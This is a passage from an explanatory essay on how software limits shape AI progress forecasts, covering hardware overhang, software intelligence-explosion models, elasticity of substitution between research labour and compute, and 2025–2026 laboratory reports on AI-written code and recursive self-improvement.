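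Agents should make software leaner where people measure speed and many users benefit, as with GPU kernels, databases and compilers. Elsewhere they will probably add code faster than they remove it. Users may still be better off, because a slow program that does exactly what they need can be worth more than a fast one that doesn't. There is no good measurement yet of how AI has changed the overall efficiency of software.

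### What is left of Brooks's essential difficulty

Brooks believed that tools could remove only the accidental work of expressing a design, not the essential work of deciding what a program should do. On his schedule, a tool that wrote all the code instantly would make a project only 1.2 times as fast. An agent that also did all the testing and debugging instantly would make it three times as fast, and only design would still take time.

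The largest successes so far had a design to start from. The C compiler had a language standard, test suites and GCC, and the proofs for the 123 libraries had fuzz tests that people had already written. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating what to prove and modelling the program correctly. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the Python interpreter example supports their argument. Its proof relied on an accurate description of Python, and the team needed 1.7 million test programs to gain confidence in that description.

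However, Brooks counted conformity to other software and institutions as essential, along with design. Agents seem well suited to this work, because the rules are usually written down and agents can check a new program against an existing one. Pike estimated that meeting outside standards took 90 to 95% of the work on the Plan 9 operating system. If agents could do all of that with almost no human effort, a similar system would take people a tenth to a twentieth of the work. Researchers with an idea for a new operating system could then try it with real programs, which Pike thought had become too much work for a university department. They would still have to persuade people to switch.

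Deciding what a program should do has proved harder to hand over to agents than writing its code. The 1980s office in Brooks's example adapted its payroll procedures to a package because a custom program cost too much. If agents can write a 100,000-line compiler for $20,000, an office today could probably afford a custom payroll program. An agent could fill in the tax rules and copy the usual features from other payroll programs. But if the night staff had an unwritten agreement about overtime, someone in the office would still have to notice it and decide whether the program should follow it.

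## 2025–2026: What forecasts of AI progress assume about software limits

If software limits what computers can do, faster chips should add little to AI until someone writes better programs. Lanier argued this in 2000, and Vinge's rule is a mathematical version of it. But chips keep improving in the meantime, and in 2010 two researchers used the same premise to argue that advanced AI, if it came late, could arrive very suddenly. More recently, forecasters have asked whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips.

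### Hardware that waits for a program

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a forecast by several AI researchers that cheap computers would exceed the brain's processing power within decades, and that software as capable as a person would probably follow within another two decades. In a blog post about their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg wrote that critics such as Lanier usually attacked the software prediction. He found some support for them in the fact that computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. He suggested that progress depended on rare insights that come one after another, in which case 10,000 people working for a year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten.

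If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving long after it can run a human-level AI. When someone writes the program, its developers can immediately run many copies of it, or a faster or bigger version. Shulman and Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". If hardware is the limit instead, the first such AI will need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford, and further growth must wait for more chips. They concluded that an early breakthrough would probably be gradual and a late one sudden.

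Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and a laboratory could first afford to run one human-level AI in 2030. If the necessary software exists by then, the laboratory can run one copy in 2030 and two in 2032. If the software takes until 2050, the laboratory can run 1,024 copies on the first day. In the second case, faster chips do nothing for this kind of AI for twenty years, and then all their gains arrive at once. Lanier's conclusion describes the period before the software breakthrough and the overhang describes the period after it, so the two are compatible.

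Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, made the same argument and wrote that most AI researchers at the time suspected software was the bottleneck. But bigger training runs later produced better language models, so developers used as much computing power as they could afford, which is closer to the gradual case.

There is still a surplus of computing power even if software isn't late, because training a model takes far more computation than running it. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, a developer with enough chips to train a leading model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies on them, each producing about ten words per second. The surplus would be much smaller if the AI needed long reasoning to match a person. If each copy took thousands of seconds to do what an expert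 does in one second, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

### Explosion or fizzle

Eth and Davidson asked what would happen if AI systems could do all the research that improves AI software. They used "software" to mean training methods, model designs, data and the programs around a model, not operating systems or compilers. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI systems doing this research, which improve the software further, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

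They illustrated this with a toy model in which progress consists of writing papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

| Efficiency doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
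|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the first case, each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress fizzles out. In the second, each doubling takes less time, and the formula gives infinite progress after eight months. The dividing line is where the number of papers needed doubles each time, because the number of AIs also doubles. Real progress would slow down at some physical limit, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

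Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson used a number r, the number of times software's efficiency doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1. They took estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that had compared efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers. The central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for SAT solvers. Even for image recognition, which they considered the most relevant, the range was 0.8 to 2.4.

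Software progress could still be fast before it fizzles. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year.

These estimates come from decades in which researchers also got more computing power nearly every year. Counting researchers as the only input credits them with progress that may have depended on bigger experiments. In a software-only explosion, the supply of chips stays fixed, so computing power would not grow as it did in those decades.

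### Substitutes and complements

Whether fixed computing power would stop an explosion depends on how well research labour can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, and a laboratory that minimises its costs responds by using 2% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. An elasticity above 1 means the inputs are substitutes, so a laboratory can make up for a shortage of one with plenty of the other. Below 1 they are complements, and whichever is scarce eventually caps output.

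Most models use the same formula. If K is computing power, L is research labour and the two have equal weight, then

research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). At an elasticity of 1, output becomes the square root of K × L. In the table, computing power stays at 1 and only labour increases.

| Research labour | Output if the elasticity is 2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 0.5 |
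|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 6.0 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 10 | 1.998 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 2 |

The last column applies Amdahl's law to a job in which half the time can be sped up. If a researcher spends half of every project thinking and half waiting for experiments, making the thinking instant would only double the pace. In the other columns, the researcher can also reorganise the work, for example by thinking harder about which experiments to run.

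Epoch AI objected that compute bottlenecks could prevent a software explosion, citing an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson's reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), calculates that this figure would limit AI research to about six times its present speed, however many AI researchers were added. Other economic estimates imply limits from 2 to about 100 times the present speed.

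Davidson thought estimates from manufacturing were a poor guide. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. He also argued that researchers need experiments rather than computing power as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips.

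A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and better algorithms don't provide more of those. Davidson replied that the world's capacity for such experiments had shrunk over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. But total computing power grew enormously in those years, so the record doesn't show what happens when it stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues also found that much of the past gain in training efficiency came from methods that work best at large scale.

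Davidson settled on an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, partly because he and the researchers he talked to found the lower ceilings implausible. He gave a 10–40% chance that software progress without more hardware could, in under a year, have the same effect as at least a 100,000-fold increase in training computation. He called these numbers very tentative.

### Evidence from four laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations of pay, staff numbers and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each for one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so they could check how much more of it the companies used per employee.

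They got opposite answers depending on how they measured the computing input. When they used total computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers and computing power were strong substitutes. When they used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that a company could run, it was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

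The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs they were studying. A later estimate for OpenAI in the same year is very different, with about 90% of its research and development computing going to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices another way.

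So the best available data can't settle whether more computing power is essential. Better data would have to come from the laboratories, ideally from experiments in which they randomly assign more chips to some teams and more researchers to others.

### Two estimates from autumn 2026

More recent forecasting models start from partial automation, which researchers can observe now, instead of assuming that AI does everything. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether better AI models already raise research output enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself. It measures capability in points on the ECI, an index that combines scores from many tests.

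Their calculation multiplies three numbers. The first is the return to research, r, which they set at 1 because both the efficiency of algorithms and research effort seemed to triple each year. The second is how much research effort grows with each ECI point. The third is how strongly capability responds to efficiency, which they set at 6.5, meaning that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, which requires each point to add at least about 15% to research effort.

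To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 hadn't shown a clear benefit from AI. Anthropic's staff later estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and research also needs things other than labour. If AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point.

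But the threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that suggests efficiency grows tenfold a year. If it does, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% gain they calculated. However, research effort may be growing faster than threefold a year, which would make the return to research lower and the threshold higher. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Cunningham and colleagues also expected the gain per point to keep rising, so it could cross the threshold soon even if it is below it now.

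Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objected to a different simplification, in which many models treat enough copies of a weak researcher as equal to a strong one. This would mean that some number of first-year students could replace the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separated capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread across more tasks without doing more work in total.

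Tadepalli estimated capability using METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on how long people spent on 96 of METR's tasks, each doubling should let AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend due to bigger training runs, Tadepalli estimated a return of 3.45 for capability, well above the 1 needed for an explosion. This estimate assumes that the tasks resemble AI research, including projects much longer than most tasks METR can test.

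The return for efficiency was only 1.07, because efficiency had grown about 2.5-fold a year, barely faster than research staff at about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and 49% of the draws led to an explosion. Tadepalli warned that this is the share of assumptions that lead to an explosion, not the probability of one. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

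The model also counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers. It leaves out what they use for experiments and training, which is the subject of Whitfill and Wu's dispute. If experiments are a bottleneck, the 49% figure is too high.

### What the laboratories report

According to Google figures reported in The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI's share of the company's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%, with people reviewing the results. Google also said that AI agents and developers together completed one complex code migration six times as fast as would have been possible a year earlier.

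These gains didn't clearly speed up AI research. Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* in October 2026. According to the news site Decrypt, the company found no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

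Seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. He reportedly called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal writes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) that AI now helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November.

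Both statements can be true, because improvements get harder to find and a laboratory needs more research effort each year just to keep progress steady. If AI supplies much of that extra effort, it is a major factor in the gains even though the pace hasn't changed. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI's contribution would be real but below the threshold.

The two statements may also refer to different things. The October finding covered capability growth up to Argon, while Kavukcuoglu was also explaining a faster release schedule and had later models to consider. A company can release versions of a model more often without its best model improving any faster. The statements would conflict only if he meant that AI had already made capability grow faster by the time of the October report. Neither statement comes from an outside observer, and Google hasn't published enough data for anyone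 else to check them.

The 88% figure helps explain why so much AI-written code could have so little effect. If the other 12% of changes had once taken 12% of engineers' time, automating them completely would make engineering only 1.14 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from people finishing the 88% more quickly. Engineering is also only part of research, which includes time spent choosing experiments and waiting for results.

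The same caution applies to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Its staff estimated a productivity gain half as large. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more relevant result, that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. If AI can both choose good experiments and write the code for them, it can speed up more of the research process.

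### Where slow software enters these models

None of these models has a separate term for operating systems, compilers or the other general-purpose software that people say has stagnated. They still include some of its effect, because the measured return to past research already reflects any time researchers lost to slow tools. Slow tools would change the forecasts only if they took up a larger share of the work once AI sped up everything else.

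This could happen first with the length of experiments. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms would shorten experiments and training runs, so progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware. But better training algorithms don't shorten the time it takes to start machines, compile code and load data. Suppose an experiment takes an hour, including ten minutes of this preparation. If better algorithms make the other 50 minutes ten times as fast, the whole experiment takes 15 minutes. It is four times as fast rather than ten, and preparation now takes up two thirds of the time. The effect would be small for a training run that lasts months but large for a series of short tests.

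Inefficient software on the chips also reduces the number of experiments a laboratory can run. Large training runs use a fifth to a half of the chips' advertised speed, so perfect software could increase the supply of experiments two- to fivefold at most. Cunningham and colleagues use this as an example of a low ceiling. AI might improve GPU kernels very quickly, but the brief spurt of progress would end when little inefficiency was left. Fivefold is a little over two doublings, and the explosion Davidson described needs almost 17, so most of the gain would have to come from better ways of training models.

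Slow tools can also delay engineering, since agents have to wait for tests and compilers. But this delay differs from a shortage of chips because the agents can rewrite the tools. Davidson makes a similar argument about research as a whole. Economists usually find that labour replaces capital more easily in the long run, possibly because people gradually find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. AI researchers might do this in days or weeks. If they did, slow tools would hold research back mainly at first, though a tool that many other programs depend on would still be hard to replace.

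Finally, old software can slow the spread of AI through the economy. A model of a software-only explosion leaves this out because it assumes the laboratory gets no new chips. Laboratories pay for chips with revenue and money from investors who expect more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues include a second loop, in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more computing power. A bank that has to connect an AI agent to COBOL programs may take years to get much use from it, and such delays would weaken this loop. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment in the past three years. The survey figure doesn't show how much of the delay comes from old software and how much from regulation, habit or AI that wasn't yet good enough.
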